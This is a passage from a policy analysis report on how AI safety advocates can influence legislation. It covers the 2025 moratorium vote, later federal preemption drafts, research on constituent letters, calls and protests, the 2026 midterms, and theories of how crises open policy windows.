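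| 28–29 June | Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | Agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions |
| 30 June | Blackburn | Dropped the deal and joined an amendment to remove the ban |
| 1 July, after 4 a.m. | The Senate | Removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |

Each set of opponents gave some senators a reason to object. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and that others did not want to risk the broadband grants. Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the country music industry had won a law against imitating artists' voices with AI. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also broke with their party over the ban, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

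Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tried to split this side by offering some of its members what they wanted. The compromise exempted laws protecting children and laws like Tennessee's, which could have satisfied the parents, the musicians and Blackburn. But it would still have stopped states from enforcing any of those laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a small legal research organization, produced an analysis that night showing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders.

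The same day, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* recounts that Davis had gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Blackburn abandoned the deal that night and sponsored the amendment to remove the ban with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins.

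The 99–1 vote makes the result look easier than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, and an amendment fails on a tie, so opponents needed all 47 Democrats and independents plus four Republicans. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a reporter's count from that evening, after Blackburn had backed out, of three likely Republican opponents. One more was enough to remove the ban. Once removal seemed certain, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision, which explains nearly all of the 52 Republican votes to remove it. Even Cruz voted for removal, and the only vote against came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole bill.

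Senator Blackburn's change of mind mattered most. She had objected to the ban, accepted the compromise, and then rejected it within about a day. Transformer gives much of the credit to campaigning by Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and other groups. That is plausible for her final rejection. She wanted to protect particular laws, and a group that could read the draft quickly and explain that it failed to protect them was giving an ally the help that Hall and Deardorff describe. But the calls from Bannon and Davis came on the same day and might have been enough on their own, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the groups.

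The AI safety groups contributed less to the earlier steps. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would have objected anyway, and the parents and musicians had their own causes. The contest was close, and a fair guess is that the safety groups modestly raised the chance that the ban would be removed. That would matter a great deal, because the ban would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law.

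The ban's opponents were defending powers that states already had, which is the easier task in Washington. They didn't have to agree on what a good AI law would say. Sanders wanted states to decide, the evangelicals and the Teamsters had different worries about technology, and a state could act on any of them. But this advantage was smaller than usual because the ban was already in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass, so opponents had to win a vote to remove it.

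### Later attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI regulation in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). They urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), and their reasons included scams, delusions fed by chatbots and harm to children. Congress left the ban out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

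The next proposal offered federal measures in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of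 advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger proposal. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would still override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Length of the override | What it offered in return |
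|---|---|---|
| House and Senate, May–June 2025 | Ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Five years | Exemptions for some state laws |
| Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Three years | Twice-yearly audits of the largest developers |
| Senate negotiators, September 2026 | Not limited to a stated period in reports of the draft | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

Supporters of overriding state laws were offering much more in return than they had 16 months earlier. The side that won in 2025 probably contributed to this, because anyone drafting a new bill knew that a ban offering nothing in return had failed. But public worry about AI and the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, also made Congress more willing to regulate, and would have led to larger concessions even without a coalition.

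Better offers are also harder for the opponents to resist together than the 2025 proposal, which all of them could reject. A safety group that cares most about catastrophic risk might give up state laws in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models. Under that deal, a children's organization would lose the state chatbot laws it had fought for and get little back, and an attorney general would lose the power to enforce them.

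### A coalition asking for new rules

On 16 September 2026, two days after Stan's report on the Senate draft, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signers, published the letter. It makes three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
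- Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models and how companies develop them, including before companies use a model internally.
- Federal rules should be a minimum, and states should stay free to go further.

The signers call these the minimum they expect from a federal framework. They also say that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", a striking claim for Consumer Reports and Common Cause to sign. Two years earlier, members of Congress had dismissed the risks behind SB 1047 as hypothetical.

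About eight of the 20 organizations work mainly on AI, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Another eight or so, such as Public Citizen and Issue One, work on democracy, corporate power or technology policy. Three represent consumers, children or young people, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank. By the formula above, the diversity score is roughly 0.65, though sorting the groups differently would change it. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, signed as an individual, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

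The missing signers matter more than the score. No union, church, company, governor or attorney general signed, though all except companies had been prominent in opposing the 2025 ban. These are the people and groups who could have told a Republican senator something new about voters at home.

The letter also shows how reaching agreement weakens a coalition's demands. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause in 2023, but the signers don't ask for one. They don't specify which models the standards should cover, what the standards should require, who would pay the evaluators or what penalty a company would face. They mention whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots only as other measures that deserve attention. They don't demand that companies report incidents to a regulator, even though they complain that companies have hidden their losses of control. A group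 that signed to get an incident-reporting law would still have to win that requirement by itself.

It is hard to see what effect the letter had on the draft. Negotiators already wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, so the Senate was already moving toward binding rules, as the coalition wanted. State laws were the only issue on which the coalition asked senators to reverse their position, and the talks stalled before it was clear whether they would. A single letter probably does little to raise the usual one-in-four chance of winning a new law.

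The next Congress may give this coalition a better chance. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president, and Lorenz found that diverse coalitions gained more from committees under divided government, while large but uniform ones did not. Under divided government, chairs need to know which bills could get past the other party. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says the varied state laws will probably survive the midterms but a federal standard is possible. In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), which gives a coalition members of both parties to brief.

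The attorneys general are the obvious partners to recruit first. They have written to Congress twice to defend state powers, which is the letter's third demand. Many are Republicans, and they enforce the laws that a federal bill would replace. They might ask for something in return, such as the right to receive incident reports from companies, which would also serve the small group's interest.

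## What letters, protests and elections add

A committee chair who has heard from a small advocacy group, its experts and its coalition partners may still doubt that any voter cares about reporting AI incidents. Only voters can remove that doubt, by writing, calling, marching or backing someone else at the next election. Organizing them usually costs more than a meeting, so a small group needs to know how many people it takes to persuade a legislator.

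### Emails and calls from constituents

The political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly assigned 120 state legislators either to receive emails from constituents or to a comparison group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Bergan (2023) recalls in *Seeking Policy Impact?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. Each targeted legislator received three emails on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three emails mean more in New Hampshire than elsewhere because a member there represents only about 3,000 people.

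*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an experiment on a Michigan bill that would make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office immediately. The researchers randomly assigned 148 legislators to a comparison group or to one of three groups that would get about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators in the call groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22.

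In New Hampshire, the coalition gained one vote for every five legislators it targeted, which took about 15 emails. In Michigan, 22 calls to each of eight legislators, or roughly 180 calls in total, would have gained about one vote. A group of ten people could organize either campaign.

The true effects are probably smaller than these experiments found. With two groups of 60 legislators, chance could move the New Hampshire result by up to 18 points either way, and experiments this small tend to get noticed when luck has inflated the effect. Each experiment also covered a single bill on which legislators heard little from the public. Bergan and Cole found few other campaign activities in Michigan, though at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. Bergan expects constituents to have less effect on highly publicized and polarizing issues, which describes AI in 2026 better than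 bullying in 2011.

Members of Congress also hear from many more people. A typical member's office received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 22 calls would have been about 2 percent of a week's total. *Writing Your Representatives* scales up from the two experiments, using smaller effects to be cautious, and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. These would cost $440,000 and $58 million respectively, including volunteers' time. The range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million messages. The model assumes every message has some effect, but in Michigan the calls after the twenty-second seemed to add nothing. The estimates are useful mainly for suggesting how much harder it is to change a vote's outcome in Congress than in a state legislature.

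*Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes in the state, while contact from constituents seemed to matter more. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because people may write mostly about bills that are already advancing.

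### Finding people who will write

Before constituents can influence anyone, a group has to persuade them to act. The best test of this comes from the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit. In July 2019 it emailed a randomly chosen four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a second referendum, asking them to write to their MP. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) reports that 3.4 percent of those emailed did so, against 0.1 percent of the rest. The request produced 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, about ten each.

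At that rate, a group that wants 22 people to contact one legislator needs about 650 supporters in that legislator's district. Few AI groups have that many in the districts that matter. The People's Vote supporters also cared about the most heated issue in British politics. Telling them that their MP disagreed with them, or that the matter was urgent, made no difference on average, although past donors responded more when told of the disagreement. The experiment counted emails sent and didn't measure whether any MP's position changed.

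A group can get more responses from a short contact list by personalizing its messages. Magee describes an experiment in which the political scientist Hahrie Han emailed 3,750 members of a health-care reform organization. Of those who received a standard appeal, 3.7 percent signed a pledge, compared with 11 percent of those whose email quoted their own earlier survey answers.

Frightening messages may make people less likely to act. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails about climate change to about 100,000 people, some of which included a paragraph on the threat to the reader's food or health. The added paragraphs made readers more favourable to climate action but cut the number who signed a petition by 15 and 13 percent. Levine and Kline think that reminding people what they stand to lose makes them less willing to give their time. Nobody has run the same test with warnings about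 AI. Still, a group that tells people AI could kill them and then asks them to make a phone call should probably test a second version that describes what a law would achieve.

### What lawmakers make of public opinion

A legislator who gets a letter has to believe that it reflects the district. In surveys, politicians rate constituents who disagree with them as less knowledgeable about the issue. Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials a fictional email about the minimum wage and found the same bias, but the officials gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue if the email cited a study. A supporter who writes about AI incidents should therefore mention a specific case or report. A campaign's form letter could include one too, though the officials also judged whether the email was a form letter.

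Legislators often don't know what their constituents think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. One likely reason is that Republican voters contacted them more.

This suggests that a group could also spend its money on polling a district and giving the legislator the result. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico, about 150 for each of the 70 seats in the lower house, about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who then voted much more in line with local opinion than the others did.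 Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data assuming that legislators share what they learn, and estimated a total effect about twice as large, though that result depends on guesses about who talks to whom.

But polls can only inform legislators who look at them. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' views. Only 11 percent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 percent in another, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. The New Mexico results concerned a vote days or weeks away, while the dashboard covered general questions from an older national survey. A group that polls a district on incident reporting should therefore probably deliver the result shortly before the committee votes.

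Poll results sent by an advocacy group can also look slanted, and letters are becoming harder to trust. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators letters on six issues, including gun control and health care. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest using the students' letters as examples. Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings that legislators' reply rates to the two kinds differed by only 2 percent overall and not at all on three of the issues. Reply rates don't measure the letters' effect on votes, but offices evidently could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, and language models have improved greatly since.

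Legislators could once judge how much voters cared about an issue by the number of letters they received, because each one took some effort to write. As that effort approaches zero, a large number of emails becomes weaker evidence of concern, and contacts that a machine can't easily fake, such as a visit to the district office, should count for more. An AI safety group would look particularly bad if a reporter found that a chatbot had written its supporters' letters without their knowledge.

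### Protests

It is hard to measure what a protest achieves, because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day is close to luck. The study compared rainy and dry counties that had the same chance of rain that day.

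More people attended the Tea Party rallies in counties where it stayed dry. Those counties later had stronger local Tea Party organizations and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote, so the rallies must have changed other people's behaviour too.

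These events drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people across a little over 500 counties, or roughly 800 to 1,500 per county. The movement also had national organizations behind it, heavy coverage on Fox News and a major party ready to adopt its demands. Dry weather may also have improved the speeches, the mood and the television pictures, so crowd size may not explain the whole effect.

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, drew news coverage and speeches in Congress about civil rights. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near these protests. When protesters themselves started violence, coverage moved towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate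 the effect of violent protests on voting. He estimated that they moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, which would have been enough to decide the 1968 election for Richard Nixon.

Critics doubt that rain isolates the effect of protests as well as it seems to. Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists 194 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might affect an outcome independently of a protest. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so 500 counties on a single day amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests. The nonviolent results in Wasow's study don't depend on rain, but they rely on adjusting for differences between counties near protests and other counties. The effect of violence may also vary. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that Los Angeles voters became more supportive of public spending on schools after the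 1992 riot. The Tea Party result is the most convincing of these, though its exact size is doubtful.

Experimental evidence supports sustained local organizing, as opposed to a single rally. Magee describes a randomized trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, in which organizers tried to make it harder for teenagers to buy alcohol. Over two and a half years they held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, and police, shops and event sponsors changed their practices. A small group could do this in a few towns, but the method would be more useful in a dispute over a data centre than in one over a federal definition.

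| Campaign | People behind the effect | What changed | Within reach of ten staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking bills, New Hampshire | About 3 emails per legislator | Support up 20 points | Yes |
| Anti-bullying bill, Michigan | 22 calls per legislator | Support up 12 points | Yes, with money for a calling firm |
| District polls, New Mexico | About 150 answers per district | Votes closer to local opinion | Yes, for a few districts |
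| People's Vote emails | A list of 119,362 supporters | About 10 emails per MP, effect on MPs unknown | No |
| Tea Party rallies | Roughly 800 to 1,500 protesters per county | More Republican votes, more conservative voting in Congress | No |

### Why majorities have not produced a federal law

Most Americans already think AI requires more caution. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general safety rules for AI developers.

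Opinion has its strongest effect on policy when voters are paying attention. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *Gay Rights in the States*, estimated support in every state for eight policies, such as civil unions. State policy followed opinion closely, especially on the policies that got more attention. Even so, states did not adopt some of the policies despite large majorities in favour. A legislator who votes against a popular but obscure rule takes little risk, because few people will notice and fewer will change their vote.

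Many voters are concerned about AI, but they have to rank it above prices, health care and immigration before it threatens a member of Congress's seat. Survey respondents also agreed that AI was moving too fast, but a voter who wants it to slow down might support licences, a ban on superintelligence or only protections for children. Republican leaders and the White House opposed most new rules through 2025, and a bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Members who wanted rules also disagreed about overriding state laws.

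Public attention can still affect what Congress talks about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) used 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets by members of Congress to test whether a rise in the public's tweets helped to predict a later rise in Congress's, beyond what Congress's own earlier tweets predicted. The public's tweets helped to predict Congress's tweets about AI in general and about AI as a source of economic growth, but not about the ethical risks of AI, the subject on which campaigners most want the public to be heard.

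One reason may be that members of Congress were already discussing ethical risks far more than the public was. About 5 percent of the public's tweets about AI concerned ethics, compared with 28 percent of Congress's, so members had probably learned about these risks from experts, staff and advocacy groups. The study can't prove that tweets caused anything, and it ends three years before ChatGPT's release. People who tweeted about AI in 2018 were also hardly typical voters.

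### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is meant to make politicians believe that they could lose their seats over their position on AI. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races. Some of it came from researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a small AI safety laboratory. Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, raised $11.7 million of its own through a super PAC and a non-profit. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long funded many of the safety groups.

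The other side had more money, although not all of the AI industry's political gifts, which totaled over $180 million, went to fighting regulation. The industry's best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, still had more than $31 million in the middle of the year. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Curi also reports that industry money had become awkward for candidates to accept, and that the industry side spent less than its opponents had expected.

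Both sides hoped to influence politicians who never faced an attack ad. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he feared a rich industry group would frighten candidates into silence, as he believes crypto money did in 2024. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Such a threat could change a candidate's position without any spending, but no study has yet measured how often that happened.

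Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, gave AI more weight, noting that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith wrote in Lawfare that AI was rarely the headline issue but that the result might be a turning point for the industry.

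These readings are compatible, because voters can elect a Congress that regulates AI without basing their votes on AI. The readings also make the groups' records hard to interpret. Leading the Future had endorsed many more Republicans than Democrats, so it would have done badly in a strong Democratic year even if no voter had heard of AI. Groups that mostly backed Democrats would have looked successful for the same reason. A fairer test would compare candidates in similar districts who took different positions on AI, and see whether those who opposed regulation lost more votes than their party did elsewhere.

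Before the vote, Shaunna Thomas, the director of Guardrails Alliance, said the test was whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand this as a central reason for their defeat. On the evidence so far, people did not clearly understand it that way. Politicians may still believe it was a central reason, and their belief could matter as much as the true cause when the new Congress decides which bills to take up.

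A ten-person group has little direct role in election spending. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, so the group would need a separate organization and donors willing to give millions. It can still benefit from others' spending by having a bill ready for newly elected members who promised one.

### Attention and partisanship

Attention can lead parties to take positions on a question that was previously open. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, 65 percent across both parties preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, and 73 percent saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators answered, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

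Democrats and Republicans split when the questions became specific. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation. Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support more government expertise on AI. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

The same happened to actual bills. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a law on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and some members denied that any bias existed. The sponsor dropped that requirement, kept the one that opened the software's records to the public, and won a unanimous vote. In Illinois, a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed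 with support from both parties. A 2021 amendment made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it, although the amendment contained no penalties.

| Law | What it required | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to records behind risk-assessment software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent for AI review of video interviews | Support from both parties |
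| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers' tests for discrimination in pricing | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition in schools and policing | Some Republican support |

Colorado's facial recognition law was stricter than its insurance law of a year earlier, but it won Republican votes. Six academics testified for it and two industry witnesses against it. On the insurance bill, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations had faced ten insurance associations, and no academics took part. Jacobson and colleagues think legislators of both parties can follow neutral experts on a new problem, but take their usual sides when a bill resembles an old fight over race or business regulation.

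All four cases are laws that passed, so they can't show how often partisanship kills a bill. The study also doesn't measure public attention. It describes the partisan split as growing after 2022, as lobbying became more organized and bills more demanding. Public attention probably contributed too, because parties have little reason to take positions on issues that nobody follows.

By 2026 the public was less divided over AI than politicians were. Majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast, yet Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic and safety advocates, and Thomas was urging Democrats to occupy the issue "boldly". That may help win seats, but a group that needs 60 Senate votes risks losing Republicans who privately favour a rule if they come to see it as the other party's. Some Democrats also objected to Guardrails' strategy, since opposing members of their party could help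 elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate.

A group working on incident reporting could follow the state cases by presenting the rule as disclosure, which won votes from both parties in Idaho and Illinois, and asking for the reports to go to an existing regulator. A new agency would face the 31-point gap on government expertise. However, an existing regulator without AI specialists may not understand the reports.

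### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign shows what mass contact with MPs can achieve when the parties aren't divided on an issue. The campaign began in 2005 and asked for a law committing Britain to cut its carbon emissions every year. Friends of the Earth had already helped to draft a bill, which MPs from the three main parties introduced. It then asked supporters to write to or visit their MPs, and well over 100,000 people made contact, more than 150 for each MP. Of the 646 MPs, 412 signed a motion calling for the law.

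Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs opposed. Carter and Childs, whom Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite, credit the campaign with a pivotal role, but competition between the parties also helped. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted to change the party's image and backed a climate bill before the Labour government did. Ministers then had to match the Conservatives or look weaker on the environment. The parties might not have competed over this particular law without the letters, but the government could have ignored the letters if the parties had not been competing.

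The People's Vote campaign had at least as much public energy as the campaign for the climate bill. Six million people signed a petition in 2019 to cancel Brexit, and a second referendum came within 12 votes of a majority in the Commons that April but never won one. Brexit was far more salient than the climate bill, but it had become the main thing dividing voters and parties, so an MP who changed sides risked losing as many supporters as they gained.

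AI policy in Britain is closer to climate policy in 2005 than to Brexit in 2019, since MPs from several parties have backed limits on superintelligence. But by spring 2026, ControlAI's email tool had produced less than a tenth of what the Big Ask did, and the group's statement had about a ninth as many MPs' signatures as the climate motion. Friends of the Earth also had a national network of local groups, built over three decades. A small AI group can't build one in a single parliament, but it could ask organizations with local branches, such as unions and churches, to put its question to their members.

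## What shocks and crises do to policy

The Big Ask campaign took three years and more than 100,000 people to win a climate law, whereas a disaster can put an issue in front of every legislator in a day. A small advocacy group can't control when a disaster happens, but it can decide how much to prepare. Political scientists have three main accounts of how events change policy, and in all three, groups that prepare have an advantage.

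### Kingdon's policy window

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US government's agenda. He described three processes, which he called streams, that run at the same time and largely separately. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask for options and then choose the best one.

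In the problem stream, officials take only a few of many possible problems seriously, and their attention often shifts suddenly after a visible event. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups share and revise ideas, often for years. An idea survives if specialists think it would work, would have a tolerable cost and would fit their values, and if the public and elected officials seem likely to accept it. The politics stream concerns whether the people in power want to act, which can change with an election or a swing in the national mood.

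A policy window is a short period in which a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts much faster than proposals can be drafted, so a proposal usually has to exist before the event that opens the window. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A ready proposal can also help keep the window open, because officials may not give a problem sustained attention until they know someone has a solution.

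A group that wants AI companies to report serious incidents would therefore decide before a crisis how to define "serious", when reports are due and which regulator should be in charge, and would show its draft to the specialists whom officials will call. In Congress, where members can attach their ideas to bills already in progress, the group would also want a version short enough to add to one of those bills.

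Kingdon's account is hard to test because a window that closes unused leaves little evidence, while any law that passes counts as proof that a window existed. This makes it easy to explain any outcome afterwards. Researchers published 311 studies applying the framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but Cairney and Zahariadis think few stay close to Kingdon's original concepts. They ask whether anyone can turn the framework from a flexible metaphor into a set of measurable causes. The prediction that unprepared groups will miss their chance is plausible, but nobody has quantified it.

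### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner, whose team followed the 98 Washington issues, had earlier worked with Bryan Jones on why policies stay the same for years and then change abruptly. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain that a government can't consider everything at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of specialists, who make minor adjustments out of public view. They call a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly, and a favourable public image usually protects it. American nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, but its monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

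Once an issue reaches the president and the leaders of Congress, newcomers join in, and most of them want change. Each step then encourages the next. In the late 1960s, for example, newspaper coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's biggest problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones can't say which of the three trends came first, because each reinforced the others. The three later stopped moving together, and specialists went back to handling crime policy.

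In this account, the size of an event is a poor guide to its effect, because a minor incident can set off a large change if pressure has been building for years. A group that waits for a large change without preparing may still benefit from it, but other people will have shaped it. Groups can prepare during the quiet years by changing how people see the issue, and they can try a state legislature when they can't make progress in Congress. The gains can last because new agencies and rules tend to stay in place after the public loses interest.

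An issue must reach the agenda before a large policy change can happen, but reaching it doesn't guarantee the change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats agenda setting and adoption as separate steps, and counts a policy as adopted only when a government formally chooses it over the alternatives. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that friction, meaning institutional resistance to change, increased at later stages of policymaking in all three countries. A shock or crisis should therefore produce a hearing more easily than a law.

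### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. This last feature helps outsiders, because officials and industry have no time to agree on an explanation before others start asking questions.

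According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the book, the attention a disaster attracted depended on factors including media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many people joined the discussion, and whether they supported existing policy. These factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, and opinions about policy mattered more for earthquakes.

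Testimony to Congress suggests why. Hurricane witnesses mostly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Earthquake witnesses also concentrated on relief when they discussed a particular earthquake, but otherwise they mostly discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which pays for research and safer building. Seismologists and engineers had this programme to defend and improve between disasters, while hurricane witnesses seem to have had nothing comparable. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* reports that these specialists know about the earthquake risk around Memphis, far from California, although the public is much less aware of it.

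An accident can quickly break a political deadlock. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, having debated much of the law's content before the spill. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 fits this pattern less well. The federal regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from the accident, which killed nobody.

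| Account | What makes change possible | A group that starts work after the event | A group that prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | Attention, a ready proposal and political will at the same time | Is still drafting when attention moves on | Can offer a finished text, if politicians want one |
| Baumgartner and Jones | The issue escapes the specialists who controlled it | Gets a change that others have shaped | Has already changed the issue's image and can choose where to act |
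| Birkland | A sudden, harmful event that everyone learns of together | Joins a debate about relief and blame | Can explain the event and point to a remedy |

### What mass shootings do to gun laws

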